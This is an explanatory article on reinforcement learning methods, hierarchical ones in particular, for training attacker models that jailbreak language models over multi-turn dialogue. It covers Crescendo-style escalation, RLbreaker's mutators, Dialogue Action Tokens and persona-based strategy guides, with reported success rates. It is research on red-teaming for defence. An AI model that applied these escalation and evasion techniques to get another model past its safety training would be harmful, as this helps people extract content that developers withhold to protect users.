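# Hierarchical reinforcement learning for multi-turn red-teaming of language models

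## Red-teaming as a sequence of decisions

Red-teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking a system to find its failures before a malicious attacker does. A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and red-teaming one means searching for inputs that draw out content its developer has trained it to withhold. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model past its safety training. Skilled people are good at finding jailbreaks, but *M2S* (2025) describes their work as slow and costly because it takes expertise and a lot of rewriting. Researchers have therefore used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, to train other language models to search for jailbreaks. Attackers could use these models too. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming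 Attacks* (2025), which presents one, acknowledges this and argues that defenders need to understand the weaknesses first.

Most of these experiments have an attacker, a target, a guard model and a judge. The attacker is the model that learns to elicit unsafe behaviour, and the target (some papers say "victim") is the model under test. The guard model is a classifier that scores text for harm. It can filter the target's inputs or outputs, or supply the attacker's reward. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2025), in *There are Levels to It*, use Llama Guard, which outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and take the probability it assigns to "unsafe" as their harm score. The judge decides whether an attack succeeded, and may be another language model, a fixed rule, or the guard model.

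Results are usually reported as an attack success rate, the share of test goals on which the judge records a success within the allowed budget. This rate depends heavily on the judge. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran five published attack methods on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. They then rescored the same attacks, counting a success only where three different judges agreed. Against OpenAI's GPT-4o, one method's rate fell from 86.8% to 17.6%, while another's fell only from 74.2% to 64.8%.

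### What a conversation adds

An utterance is one complete message from one party. A turn is one attacker utterance and the target's reply. A trajectory is the whole sequence of turns in one attempt.

Many safety mechanisms work best when a single message states a harmful aim. Over a conversation, the attacker can spread that aim across several messages, none of which would look alarming alone. Early turns set up an innocent context or collect background. By the time the request becomes specific, the target may have accepted part of the framing, and the text it is continuing includes its own earlier replies. Zhang and colleagues point out that the attack exploits the same ability to carry context forward that makes a chatbot useful, so a developer cannot simply remove that ability.

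The best-known evidence comes from human testers. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks yet* reported success rates above 70% on HarmBench for people working over several turns, against defences with reported single-digit rates under automated single-turn attack. That comparison changes both the attacker, from program to human, and the format, from single prompt to conversation. *MultiBreak* (2026) comes closer to a controlled test. It tested models on the same harmful intents in both formats and found more first-try failures in dialogue. However, a separate system wrote the single-turn prompts, so some of the gap may be due to how the prompts were written rather than to the format.

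There is also evidence that the multi-turn format matters less than it seems to. *M2S* condenses finished multi-turn jailbreaks into single prompts, and reports that these combine much of the effectiveness of multi-turn attacks with the efficiency of single-turn ones. If this holds generally, part of the benefit of a conversation is that each reply gives the attacker information for wording the next message, and the wording found this way may then work without the conversation.

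### A dialogue or a series of attempts

Papers use "multi-turn" for two different arrangements. In a dialogue, the target has the whole conversation in front of it each time it replies. If $x_t$ is the attacker's utterance at turn $t$, $y_t$ the reply and $H_{t-1}$ everything that both parties wrote before, then the target $M$ produces

$$y_t = M(x_t \mid H_{t-1}).$$

In a series of separate attempts, the target's reply to each message $x_t$ is just $M(x_t)$. The attacker records what failed and adjusts, but the target receives nothing from earlier attempts. A context-aware target receives the whole conversation, while a myopic one receives only the latest message.

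Belaire and colleagues place two earlier automated systems, MART and Rainbow Teaming, in the second group because each round stands alone, although both systems improve their prompts over many rounds. They argue that leaving out the history often inflates the attacker's success, because the target lacks the context it needs to defend itself. *MT-JailBench* argues instead that the attacker exploits the accumulated context. These arguments can both be right, because a history gives the attacker material to build on and gives the target evidence of where the conversation is heading. Only measurement on a particular target can show which effect is larger.

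Many systems mix the two arrangements. They hold a dialogue, but after a refusal they may retry the turn with a reworded message or roll the conversation back to an earlier point. The attacker's history then includes a failed attempt that the target's history no longer contains. Zhang and colleagues compared each method in its original configuration, with up to 50 interactions, against a limited one with at most ten interactions, three retries per turn and no restarts. On GPT-4o, the success rate of ActorBreaker, which can switch to a new line of approach when one fails, fell from 64.8% to 30.8% under the limits. The rate for Crescendo, which follows a single gradual approach, rose from 74.2% to 79.3%. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many turns, retries and restarts were allowed.

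### The conversation as a Markov decision process

The standard mathematical model of a learner that acts over time is the Markov decision process. At each step the learner is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) defines the process by five components: states, actions, rewards, transition probabilities and a discount factor. The table compares a harmless example, a tutor working with a pupil, with the red-teaming conversation as Belaire and colleagues model it.

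| Component | Tutoring session | Red-teaming conversation |
|---|---|---|
| State $s_t$ | The lesson so far | The conversation so far, both sides included |
| Action $a_t$ | The tutor's next message | The attacker's next utterance |
| Transition $T$ | How likely the pupil is to give each possible answer | How likely the target is to produce each possible reply |
| Reward $r_t$ | A mark for each answer, or only for the final test | A score such as the harmfulness of the target's reply |
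| Discount $\gamma$ | How much less a late success counts than an early one | The same |

The new state is the old transcript with two more messages at the end. Since the target generates text token by token, the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it.

A process is "Markov" if the next state depends only on the current state and action. A conversation fits this definition when the state is the entire transcript, as it is here, because the state then includes any early remarks that matter later. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that any process can be made Markov by enlarging the state until it holds the whole past. Some things stay hidden from the attacker, such as the target's internal activity and any standing instructions from its developer. Standing instructions that never change do little harm to the Markov assumption,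 since they are part of the rule that produces replies. A filter that grew stricter without leaving any trace in the transcript would violate the assumption, and the attacker would then face a partially observable process.

The learner's aim is to maximise its expected return, the discounted sum of rewards from the present step onward:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the learner has a slight incentive to reach it sooner. With $\gamma = 0$, the learner would pursue only the immediate reward. $\gamma$ can be 1 when the episode length is known in advance, and Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *MJ*, use this value for their conversations. Their rewards range from −1 to 1. An attacker receives −1 if it refuses to write the message, which can happen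 when it is built from a safety-trained model.

These definitions also make the distinction between a dialogue and repeated attempts exact. In a contextual bandit, the learner sees a situation, acts and collects a reward, but its action does not affect the next situation. Repeated attempts on a myopic target fit this description because the attacker learns from each attempt while the target's state stays the same. In a dialogue, an utterance that earns no immediate reward can still be the best choice because of the state it leads to. Belaire and colleagues object that earlier attackers treated this sequential problem as a bandit by borrowing reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique developers use to tune chatbots on scores for single replies.

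### Policies, critics and advantages

A policy is the rule by which a learner chooses: for each state, a probability for each action. When the attacker is a language model, the policy is the model, and training adjusts its weights. The value of a state, $V(s)$, is the return that the policy earns on average from there on. The action value, $Q(s,a)$, is the average return after one particular action in that state, with the policy in charge again afterwards. *Gradient Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the usual definition of advantage as the difference between the two:

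$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

Suppose a tutor halfway through a lesson is equally likely to draw a diagram or repeat the rule. Pupils pass 70% of the time after the diagram and 30% after hearing the rule again. The value of the state is 0.5, so drawing the diagram has an advantage of +0.2 and repeating the rule has an advantage of −0.2.

The learner has to estimate these quantities from experience. In an actor-critic method, as *Vejde* (2025) describes it, an actor produces the action probabilities and a critic estimates the value of each state. A good critic helps with credit assignment, which means working out which earlier choices raised or lowered a later reward. If the critic's estimate rises sharply after one message, that message can receive credit at once, even though the reward is still several turns away.

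Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is an actor-critic method that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced to keep training stable. It makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, while limiting how far one update can profitably go. Let $\rho$ be the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. PPO maximises the average of

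$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\ 1-\epsilon,\ 1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where the clip function holds $\rho$ between the two bounds. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising a good action's probability by more than 20% brings no further gain. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82. The same objective with no clipping or other restraint averaged −0.39.

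The critic is a burden when the policy is a large language model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) points out that it is typically a second model of comparable size, and that it must estimate a value at every token even though the reward usually arrives only at the last. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the same paper introduced for mathematical reasoning, does without one. It samples a group of $G$ outputs for the same prompt, scores them, and measures each against the rest:

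$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Every token of output $i$ gets the advantage $\hat{A}_i$, and the update keeps PPO's clipped ratio. Suppose four tutoring sessions start from the same question and only the first ends in a pass, for rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 (again invented). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the first session gets +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. If all four fail, every numerator is zero and the group provides no learning signal. *OR Else* (2026) notes more generally that how informative the estimate is depends on the group's size and the diversity of its rewards.

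GRPO was first used on single answers, but a conversation is a series of them. Giving every turn the same score credits wasted turns as much as decisive ones. Park and colleagues, among others, tried to fix this in 2026.

### Two levels of choice

Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides each decision between a high-level policy and a low-level policy. Suppose a pupil is stuck on adding fractions. Based on the lesson so far, the high-level policy, here called the strategy policy, picks an approach, such as using a picture or going back to an easier sum. It passes that choice as a short instruction, called the guide, to the low-level policy, or utterance policy, which writes the message token by token: "If you cut a pizza into four slices and eat one, how much have you eaten?" After the pupil answers, the strategy policy chooses again. Belaire and colleagues built their attacker with this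 two-policy structure.

The idea is far older than language models. An early survey, also titled *Reinforcement Learning*, describes learners with a collection of behaviours and a gating function that selects which one to run. In 1990, Maes and Brooks trained the gating function to select among fixed behaviours. A year later, Mahadevan and Connell trained the behaviours instead and kept the gating function fixed. The common formalism now is the option, which Klissarov and colleagues define as a low-level policy with a condition on the states where it may start and a probability of stopping in each state. A high-level policy chooses among the options. The tutor's options can start in any state and stop at the end of one message.

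*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) presents hierarchy as an approach to two difficulties, sparse rewards and long horizons, and red-teaming has both. A sparse reward is zero almost everywhere or comes only at the end. If an untrained attacker succeeds in one conversation out of a hundred and receives 1 for a success and 0 otherwise, about 92% of GRPO groups of eight will contain no success. Even with groups of 64, the number of samples per question in *DeepSeekMath*, about 53% will contain none. The horizon is long when counted in tokens. Ten attacker utterances of sixty tokens each require 600 token choices before the final verdict, but only ten choices of approach.

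Hierarchy could help in two ways. First, randomly varying the approach produces different conversations, whereas randomly varying tokens mostly rephrases the same idea, so the learner may find its first successes sooner. Second, credit assignment is easier when fewer decisions could have led to the reward. Klissarov and colleagues give the analogy of a researcher looking back over a failed experiment, who can review a handful of decisions about data and metrics more quickly than every keystroke. However, the split doesn't create any reward, so if every available approach fails, both policies receive only zero rewards.

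A hierarchy does not expand what a learner can in principle do. In a fully observed Markov decision process, some policy over the basic actions is always optimal, and a fixed set of approaches may exclude it. A badly chosen set can slow learning, and finding a good one may take more work than solving the problem directly.

In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tested whether the expected benefits appear in practice, using four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot navigates mazes or pushes blocks. Hierarchical learners did well, while ordinary, single-level ones made almost no progress. But when the researchers trained a single-level learner on the experience a hierarchical one had gathered, it did about as well on three of the four tasks, provided that its training summed rewards over several steps. They concluded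 that most of the benefit came from better exploration and little from easier learning. Simpler exploration techniques also made single-level learners competitive. The researchers limit their conclusion to the tasks they studied, and controlling a simulated robot is very different from conducting a dialogue.

There is similar evidence from red-teaming. Zhang and colleagues compared a pool of explicitly different strategies with one fixed strategy run repeatedly with random variation in the wording, keeping the other parts of the attack constant. The fixed strategy reached a high success rate within the first few runs. The pool's success rate rose more slowly but ended at about the same level. Neither system had a strategy policy trained by reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show what such a policy might add. But it suggests that a single-level attacker with the same number of varied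 attempts would be a demanding baseline for one.

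## 2022 to 2024: the first learned attackers and two-level dialogue training

### Learning to write a single question

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), a team based mostly at DeepMind, trained one of the early reinforcement learning attackers. One language model wrote questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier scored each reply for offensiveness. The attacker and the chatbot both ran on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Any offensive reply counted as a success, whatever the question was about.

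At first the attacker had no special training. Prompted simply to list questions one might ask somebody, it wrote half a million, of which 3.7% drew an offensive reply. The researchers trained the attacker to imitate these successful questions, and then used an actor-critic method to maximise the average score

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\,[\,r(x,y)\,],$$

where $p$ is the attacker, $x$ its question, $y$ the chatbot's reply and $r$ the classifier's score. The success rate rose above 40%. However, 78% of the questions now shared a single word, because the attacker had settled on one hypothetical scenario and kept asking about it. The reward pays as much for the hundredth version of a question as for the first, so nothing in it encourages the attacker to look elsewhere.

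Perez and colleagues limited this collapse by penalizing the attacker for drifting from its earlier wording habits. The 40% figure came with the weakest penalty they tried. With the strongest, the questions were about as varied and as effective as those of paid human testers. Variety matters in red-teaming because thousands of versions of one question reveal only one weakness.

Each training episode ended after a single reply. The attacker chose many tokens but made only one move in the conversation, so the problem was a contextual bandit at the level of turns. A harmless opening remark that would have helped a third message succeed would have earned almost no reward, and training would have made the attacker less likely to use it.

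The same paper contains evidence that later turns matter. In a separate experiment, the researchers let the attacker and the chatbot alternate for up to eight utterances each, and collected 4,000 conversations per method. The share of offensive replies tended to rise over the conversation for every adversarial method. An offensive reply was also more likely after a run of them, although some of this may be selection, since a conversation that has already produced several is probably on a subject that draws them. The attackers in these conversations worked from written instructions and examples, and were not trained on the conversations by reinforcement learning.

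*Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) trained attackers over several rounds. These attackers tended to drop topics on which they rarely succeeded and move to easier ones. This kind of strategic choice emerged without a separate strategy policy, but it is a drawback for red-teaming if the developer wants to test a difficult topic.

### Escalation designed by hand

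People had meanwhile worked out how to use the earlier turns of a conversation in an attack. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) introduced Crescendo, which opens with an innocuous question related to the goal and moves towards it in small steps. Each step builds on what the target has just written, so the attacker's messages contain little that a filter could catch.

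The automated version uses a language model to write the next question, given feedback on whether the target refused and how close its reply came to the goal. Russinovich and colleagues tested it on a subset of AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and reported that it outperformed earlier methods by 29–61% on GPT-4 and 49–71% on Google's Gemini Pro.

A later test suggests that defences built against single messages can fail to stop this kind of attack. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) ran automated Crescendo against a model protected by circuit breakers, a defence that acts on a model's internal representations. The scoring model counted 54.2% of the attempts as successes, whereas earlier work had found an average success rate of 3.8% for a range of single-turn attacks on the same defence. The 54.2% is uncertain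 because the researchers found that the scoring model did not always apply their definition of success. They repeated some attacks by hand to check.

Crescendo needs no training, so it is easy to set up and a natural baseline for methods that need it. Its weakness is its fixed escalation strategy, which people designed. It doesn't update the attacking model's weights or learn a value function, so if one of two harmless openings leads to success far more often, Crescendo doesn't learn to favor it in later conversations.

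### RLbreaker: learning which edit to make

Other automated attacks of the period kept a stock of prompts and altered them with mutators, which are fixed rewriting operations, chosen at random. Chen, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *When LLM Meets DRL*, replaced the random choice with a learned one. Their system, RLbreaker, starts with a harmful question that the target should refuse and some text to put around it. It then repeats the following cycle at most five times:

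1. A text encoder turns the current prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its meaning.
2. A small neural network reads the embedding and assigns a probability to each of five mutators: rephrase, shorten, expand, write something similar, or combine with another prompt.
3. A separate helper model carries out the chosen edit.
4. The target answers the new prompt.
5. During training, the system compares this answer with a reference answer from a model that lacks safety training. Their similarity is the reward.

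If $\Phi$ is the encoder, $u_t$ the target's answer and $\hat{u}$ the reference answer, the reward is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings:

$$r_t = \cos\big(\Phi(u_t),\,\Phi(\hat{u})\big).$$

The measure is close to 1 when the two answers are about the same thing. Chen and colleagues chose it because a target sometimes produces harmful text unrelated to the question, and a plain harm classifier would reward that text.

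Training changes only the small network, which chooses each edit. The helper model writes all the text, and its weights stay fixed. The choices are edits to a prompt rather than moves in a dialogue, and the target receives each version without the earlier ones in its context. The network must still learn a sequence of choices, because every edit changes the prompt it faces next. For example, expanding a prompt might achieve nothing until a later step rephrases it.

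The network does not read the target's reply. Chen and colleagues left it out to save computation, reasoning that the reward already reflects the reply's quality. This is true during training, but at test time the network gives two identical prompts the same mutator probabilities even if the target refused one and nearly complied with the other.

RLbreaker also uses PPO without a critic. It argues that a poor estimate of a state's value does more harm than good, so it weights each choice by the discounted sum of later rewards instead of by an advantage. The drawback is that better and worse choices are harder to tell apart. Suppose shortening a harmless essay leads to total rewards of 2.1, expanding it leads to 1.9, and the average is 2.0. Advantages of +0.1 and −0.1 would make shortening more likely and expanding less likely. With the raw totals, both become more likely, shortening slightly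 more so, and the learner has to find the difference over many samples.

The main comparison used AdvBench questions that were not used in training, and GPT-4 judged whether the target had answered them. On Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta, RLbreaker succeeded on 52.5% of questions, against 15.0% for the best of five other attacks. On Mixtral, another open model, the figures were 100% and 67.5%. The margin was smaller on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, at 36.9% against 30.0%. These models date from 2023 and early 2024, and the results are now mainly of historical interest.

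Chen and colleagues' ablations are more useful for the question of hierarchy. Success fell noticeably when a random chooser or a prompted language model selected the mutators instead of the trained network, so the learned choice contributed something. A version that picked tokens directly from the vocabulary never succeeded, but it added tokens one at a time to the end of the question, which makes it a weak stand-in for an attacker that starts out as a fluent language model.

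RLbreaker's results also show that the reward tracked success only loosely. On Mixtral, two rival methods produced answers with higher average similarity to the references than RLbreaker's, but GPT-4 judged far fewer of them successful. On Llama-2-70B, PAIR had an average similarity of 0.70 and succeeded on fewer than 1% of questions, while RLbreaker averaged 0.80 and succeeded on half. TrailBlazer, a system from 2026, later gave this kind of chooser a memory of past attempts.

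### ArCHer: valuing whole utterances

RLbreaker did not train a language model, so it avoided the difficulty of training one over a long conversation. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) addressed that difficulty directly, for dialogue and tool-use tasks unrelated to red-teaming.

ArCHer estimates value for whole utterances but chooses what to write token by token. If every action were a single token, the learner would have to trace a reward at the end of a conversation back through hundreds of steps. Treating each utterance as an action reduces the number of steps, but leaves too many possible actions to compare when looking for the best one.

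The upper level is a critic that learns both the action value $Q(s,a)$ and the state value $V(s)$, where the state $s$ is the conversation so far and the action $a$ is a whole utterance. Training reduces two squared errors:

$$J_Q = \mathbb{E}\big[\big(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma \bar{V}(s')\big)^2\big],$$

$$J_V = \mathbb{E}\big[\big(V(s) - \bar{Q}(s,a)\big)^2\big].$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the conversation after the other party has replied, and the bars mark slowly updated copies that keep the targets steady. The first error is small when the value of an utterance equals its reward plus the discounted value of the resulting conversation. This is temporal-difference learning, which updates each estimate using the next one instead of waiting for the episode to end. In the second error, the utterances $a$ are newly sampled from the current policy, so $V$ follows the policy as it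 improves.

The lower level is the language model itself, which writes an utterance of $L$ tokens. Its training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{L} A(s,a)\,\log \pi\big(a^i \mid s, a^{1:i-1}\big)\Big],$$

where $A(s,a)$ is the utterance's advantage according to the critic and $\pi(a^i \mid \cdot)$ is the probability of the $i$-th token given everything before it. The advantage of the whole utterance thus takes the place of an end-of-message reward. To the lower level, the task is much like ordinary training on single replies, except that the score now includes an estimate of the future.

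As an example with invented numbers, suppose a tutor asks a pupil which step is confusing, a question that earns no immediate reward. The critic estimates the value of the conversation after the pupil's answer at 0.60, so with $\gamma = 0.95$ the question has a value of 0.57. If the average value at that point was 0.50, the question's advantage is +0.07, and training makes every token in it somewhat more likely. Training on immediate reward alone would give the question no credit.

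This arrangement also reduces the interaction needed for training. The critic can learn from old conversations, whereas PPO discards its data after each round of updates. The token-level policy trains against the critic's estimates, so it can train on new wordings without needing a reply from the other party to each one. This would help in red-teaming if queries to the target cost money or were rate-limited.

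Zhou and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to use an utterance-level critic. Under their assumptions, the worst-case bound on the squared error of the advantage is $\gamma\sqrt{L}$ times larger for a token-level critic, or 7.6 times larger for utterances of $L = 64$ tokens and $\gamma = 0.95$. The typical difference could be much smaller, since this factor only compares worst-case bounds.

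The paper's best-known claim, a hundredfold gain in sample efficiency, rests on one comparison in the game of Twenty Questions. The model has to identify a hidden word from a list of 157 and loses a point for every turn without the right answer. PPO needed more than 100,000 samples to bring its average score just above −17, while ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000. That score is close to −20, which is complete failure, so the comparison covers the early part of learning and gives little evidence of how the two methods would compare at a high level of play.

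ArCHer did best on four of the five tasks, including one in which the model shops on a simulated website, and matched the best alternative on the fifth, a simple detective game. The comparison with a method called CHAI bears on whether the writer needs training at all. CHAI keeps the writer frozen and uses a critic to pick the best of five candidate utterances. It improved faster than ArCHer at first but often levelled off lower. The critic can only choose among utterances the frozen model was already likely to write, and Zhou and colleagues suspect that this kind of reranking leaves little room for improvement.

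ArCHer gives every token of an utterance the same advantage, but one variant assigns credit more precisely. An additional network predicts the utterance's advantage from the words written so far, and training subtracts this prediction at each token. If the opening words already make the outcome predictable, the remaining tokens receive little credit or blame. This helped considerably in a game that required longer and more varied questions, but it requires training another model.

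Most of ArCHer's experiments used GPT-2, a model with about 100 million parameters. In the one test with a 7-billion-parameter model, the larger model learned faster. A program scored the tasks exactly, whereas red-teaming relies on a fallible judge, and a critic trained on faulty scores also learns to predict the faults. ArCHer's upper level evaluates utterances after the policy has written them rather than choosing an approach, and researchers have since disagreed about whether this makes the method hierarchical.

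### Dialogue Action Tokens: steering a frozen model

In *Dialogue Action Tokens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) built an upper level that does make a choice at every turn, and they tested it on red-teaming. It is a small planner trained to steer a frozen language model. They froze the model because a language model trained hard on a reward can drift away from normal language and eventually become unintelligible.

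At turn $t$, the frozen model reads the conversation $e_t$ and produces an internal summary $g(e_t)$. The planner $\pi$ turns this summary into a vector $z_t$ of 64 numbers. A fixed matrix $W$ expands the vector into two artificial tokens, which correspond to no actual words. The system places them in front of the conversation, and the frozen model $f$ writes the next utterance $x_t$:

$$z_t = \pi\big(g(e_t)\big), \qquad x_t \sim f\big(\,\cdot \mid z_t W \,\|\, e_t\big),$$

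where $\|$ means that one sequence follows the other. The planner thus makes one decision per turn, in a space small enough for standard methods from robotics, where actions are also lists of numbers.

Training has two stages. In the first, self-cloning, the planner and $W$ learn to reproduce what the frozen model would have written without them. This brings no improvement, but it lets the second stage start from fluent text. In that stage, the researchers freeze $W$, generate conversations with small random changes to the planner's vectors, and train the planner on the stored results with an actor-critic method. The critic estimates the return from each conversation and vector, so training can credit a vector for a success several turns later.

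The red-teaming test used three-turn conversations about the 159 HarmBench requests. The attacker and the target were both Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta. Without steering, the attacker succeeded on 5.0% of the requests. Self-cloning barely changed that rate, at 5.7%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 28.9%. GCG, which optimises a string of characters for each request, reached 18.9%. Against the older Llama-2-7B, which was not used in the planner's training, steering raised the attacker's success rate from 3.1% to 18.9%, but GCG reached 32.1%.

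The model stayed frozen, so the planner must be responsible for the large jump from 5% to 29%. In the examples that Li and colleagues inspected, the steered attacker often used its first two turns to set up the last one, much as Crescendo does, while the unsteered attacker argued with the target without success. The planner seems to have learned to escalate without anyone specifying it, although a few selected conversations are weak evidence for that.

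Two features of the test make 28.9% hard to interpret. Training drew on the same 159 requests used for testing, so the result shows performance on a new target but not on new requests. The classifier that judged success also supplied the training reward, in a softened form, so some of the gain could come from learning what satisfies that classifier. The comparison with other methods doesn't rule this out, because none of them had trained a planner on 120,000 conversations scored by that classifier.

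### A second test in RedTWIZ

In *RedTWIZ*, Horal, Pina and colleagues (2025) at NOVA University of Lisbon adapted the planner for the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, a competition in which some teams attacked AI coding assistants and others defended them. They extended the conversations to five turns and trained on conversations with two targets. They also changed the reward by subtracting a penalty for harm in the attacker's own message, as scored by a guard model. The penalty was heaviest on the first turn and fell steadily to zero by the last.

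The penalty hand-codes something a critic should be able to learn. If an aggressive opening makes the target defensive, later rewards fall, and a good critic would assign that opening a lower value without the penalty. The penalty may help when the critic is poor or data are scarce, but it also assumes that gradual escalation is best, which reduces the chance of finding an approach that works differently.

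The gains were much smaller than in the original test. The table gives success rates on goals the planner had not seen in training.

| Target | Without steering | With steering | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 51.00% | 57.25% | 6.25 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 66.25% | 70.25% | 4.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.50% | 33.50% | 3.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.25% | 77.25% | 1.00 |

All four differences favour steering, but Horal and colleagues report no error bars. Their rates are multiples of 0.25 percentage points, which would fit 400 test conversations per figure. With 400 conversations behind each rate, chance alone could easily shift the gap between two rates near 60% by three or four points. The judges' mistakes add more noise. On labelled examples, the two judges that the team used in the competition were right 79% of the time for malicious code and 77% for malicious explanations.

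The planner's modest benefit in RedTWIZ, compared with the earlier 24-point gain, may have several causes. The unsteered attacker already succeeded often, which left less room to improve on some targets. The cybersecurity and coding goals were new to the planner. RedTWIZ also used different models for the reward and the final verdict, so the planner had no advantage from having trained on the judge. The experiments differ in too many ways to say how much each factor contributed, but the RedTWIZ test is harder to pass.

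RedTWIZ has another component that its designers call a hierarchical planner. It chooses one of seven attack methods for a whole conversation, and the method then runs to the end. Because each choice is followed by a complete conversation and a single result, this is a bandit problem. The rule that the team adopted for the competition, known as the upper confidence bound, picks the method $i$ with the highest

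$$\hat{\mu}_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_i}},$$

where $\hat{\mu}_i$ is the method's success rate so far, $n_i$ the number of times it has run, $n$ the total number of runs and $c$ a constant. The second term is a bonus for methods with little data. Suppose a tutor has given 200 lessons, with $c = 1$. Diagrams worked in 80% of 100 lessons, and stories in 70% of 10. The scores are 1.03 and 1.43, so the tutor tries another story. (These numbers are invented too.)

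On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the hardest target, rotating through the seven methods succeeded in 29.0% of conversations, compared with 65.5% for the upper confidence bound rule and 70.5% for another bandit rule. The gain was only six to eight points on two easier targets, where most methods already worked. On Claude, choosing the right method for the conversation therefore helped far more than steering the wording within it, partly because the rotation included methods that did badly on Claude and the rule could improve by dropping them.

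The competition was harder than these trials. The full system had an overall success rate of 34.9% in the second tournament, the second-highest among the attacking teams, and 12.3% in the third, after the defenders strengthened their models.

### What nobody had yet trained

None of these systems learned both a readable strategy for red-teaming and how to word it. RLbreaker chooses among named kinds of editing, which don't describe an approach to a conversation. RedTWIZ can show which method works on which target, but it chooses a method once and cannot change it after a bad reply. The planner in Dialogue Action Tokens can revise its choice every turn, but it passes down a list of 64 numbers. Li and colleagues left to future work whether those numbers could be put into words. Without a description, the numbers are less useful to a defender, because it is easier to train a model against a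 described approach than against an unexplained vector.

Keeping one level fixed had made learning simpler, because when the writer doesn't change, a choice by the upper level has much the same effect throughout training. If the writer is also learning, the same guide can produce a different message from one week to the next. When the conversation then fails, the training method has to distinguish a wrong approach from one the writer carried out badly.

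## August 2025: one policy for strategy, another for wording

In August 2025, Belaire and colleagues posted a design that trains both the strategy policy and the utterance policy and passes a text guide between them. The paper was first titled *Automatic LLM Red Teaming* and later renamed *There are Levels to It*.

### One turn, from history to reply

Each turn has four steps:

1. The strategy policy $\pi_1$ reads the conversation so far, $s_t$, and the goal $\sigma$, which is the harmful request that the attacker wants the target to fulfil. It produces a guide, $g_t$.
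2. The utterance policy $\pi_2$ reads the conversation and the guide, and writes the message $a_t$ token by token.
3. The target $M$ reads the conversation and the new message, and writes the reply $y_t$.
4. A guard model scores the message and the reply for harm, and the system adds both to the conversation.

In symbols,

$$g_t \sim \pi_1(\cdot \mid s_t, \sigma), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_2(\cdot \mid s_t, g_t), \qquad y_t \sim M(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t).$$

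As a harmless example, suppose the two policies are tutoring a pupil who added a quarter and a quarter and got two eighths. The strategy policy chooses the guide "have the pupil check with a drawing". The utterance policy then writes, "Shade two quarters of a square. How much of it is shaded?" The pupil answers, "Half," and the strategy policy chooses the next guide.

Each new state adds only the message and the target's reply to the previous state, so the target never sees the guide and the strategy policy does not see it again. The strategy policy therefore has no list of the approaches it has tried and can only infer them from the messages they produced.

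### Ten fixed guides or a written one

In the main version, the strategy policy is a classifier that reads the conversation and assigns a probability to each of ten guides. Eight of them tell the utterance policy to speak as a particular kind of person. These personas differ in how much they claim to know and in whether their reason for asking is professional or personal. The other two guides are generic follow-ups without a persona, one asking the target to clarify something and the other asking about how it responds.

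Each guide is fixed except for two blanks, one for the original question and one for the current topic. The system fills the topic blank with words that a critic rates as important. Belaire and colleagues also tried picking these words at random, which worked about as well in the end but made training unstable.

The strategy policy has only ten choices per turn, so training can try each one many times, although five turns still allow 100,000 sequences. But the policy cannot choose an approach that is missing from the list. Klissarov and colleagues illustrate this kind of limit with a robot that has a ready-made skill for opening doors. The skill saves the robot a lot of learning, but it may fail on a stuck door that needs an unusual push. The ten guides are less rigid than this skill because the utterance policy can carry out each one in many ways.

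In the second version, the strategy policy is a language model that reads the conversation and the original question and writes an instruction of fewer than 25 tokens. The instruction can address details of the last reply. In tutoring, for example, it might be "point out that the pupil added the bottom numbers". Belaire and colleagues also give a different description of this version, in which the model revises one of the templates for grammar and coherence. That would limit it to the ten listed approaches, whereas writing new instructions could let it use others.

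Letting the strategy policy write guides freely makes learning harder, because its choice is again a string of tokens. Two guides that mean the same thing may share few words, so it is harder to tell how often an approach has worked.

Both versions produce guides that a person can read, unlike the 64 numbers that the planner in Dialogue Action Tokens passes down. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that people can more easily follow and correct an agent's reasoning when its decisions are meaningful skills. That benefit depends on the messages doing what the guides describe.

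### Why only the strategy policy is told the goal

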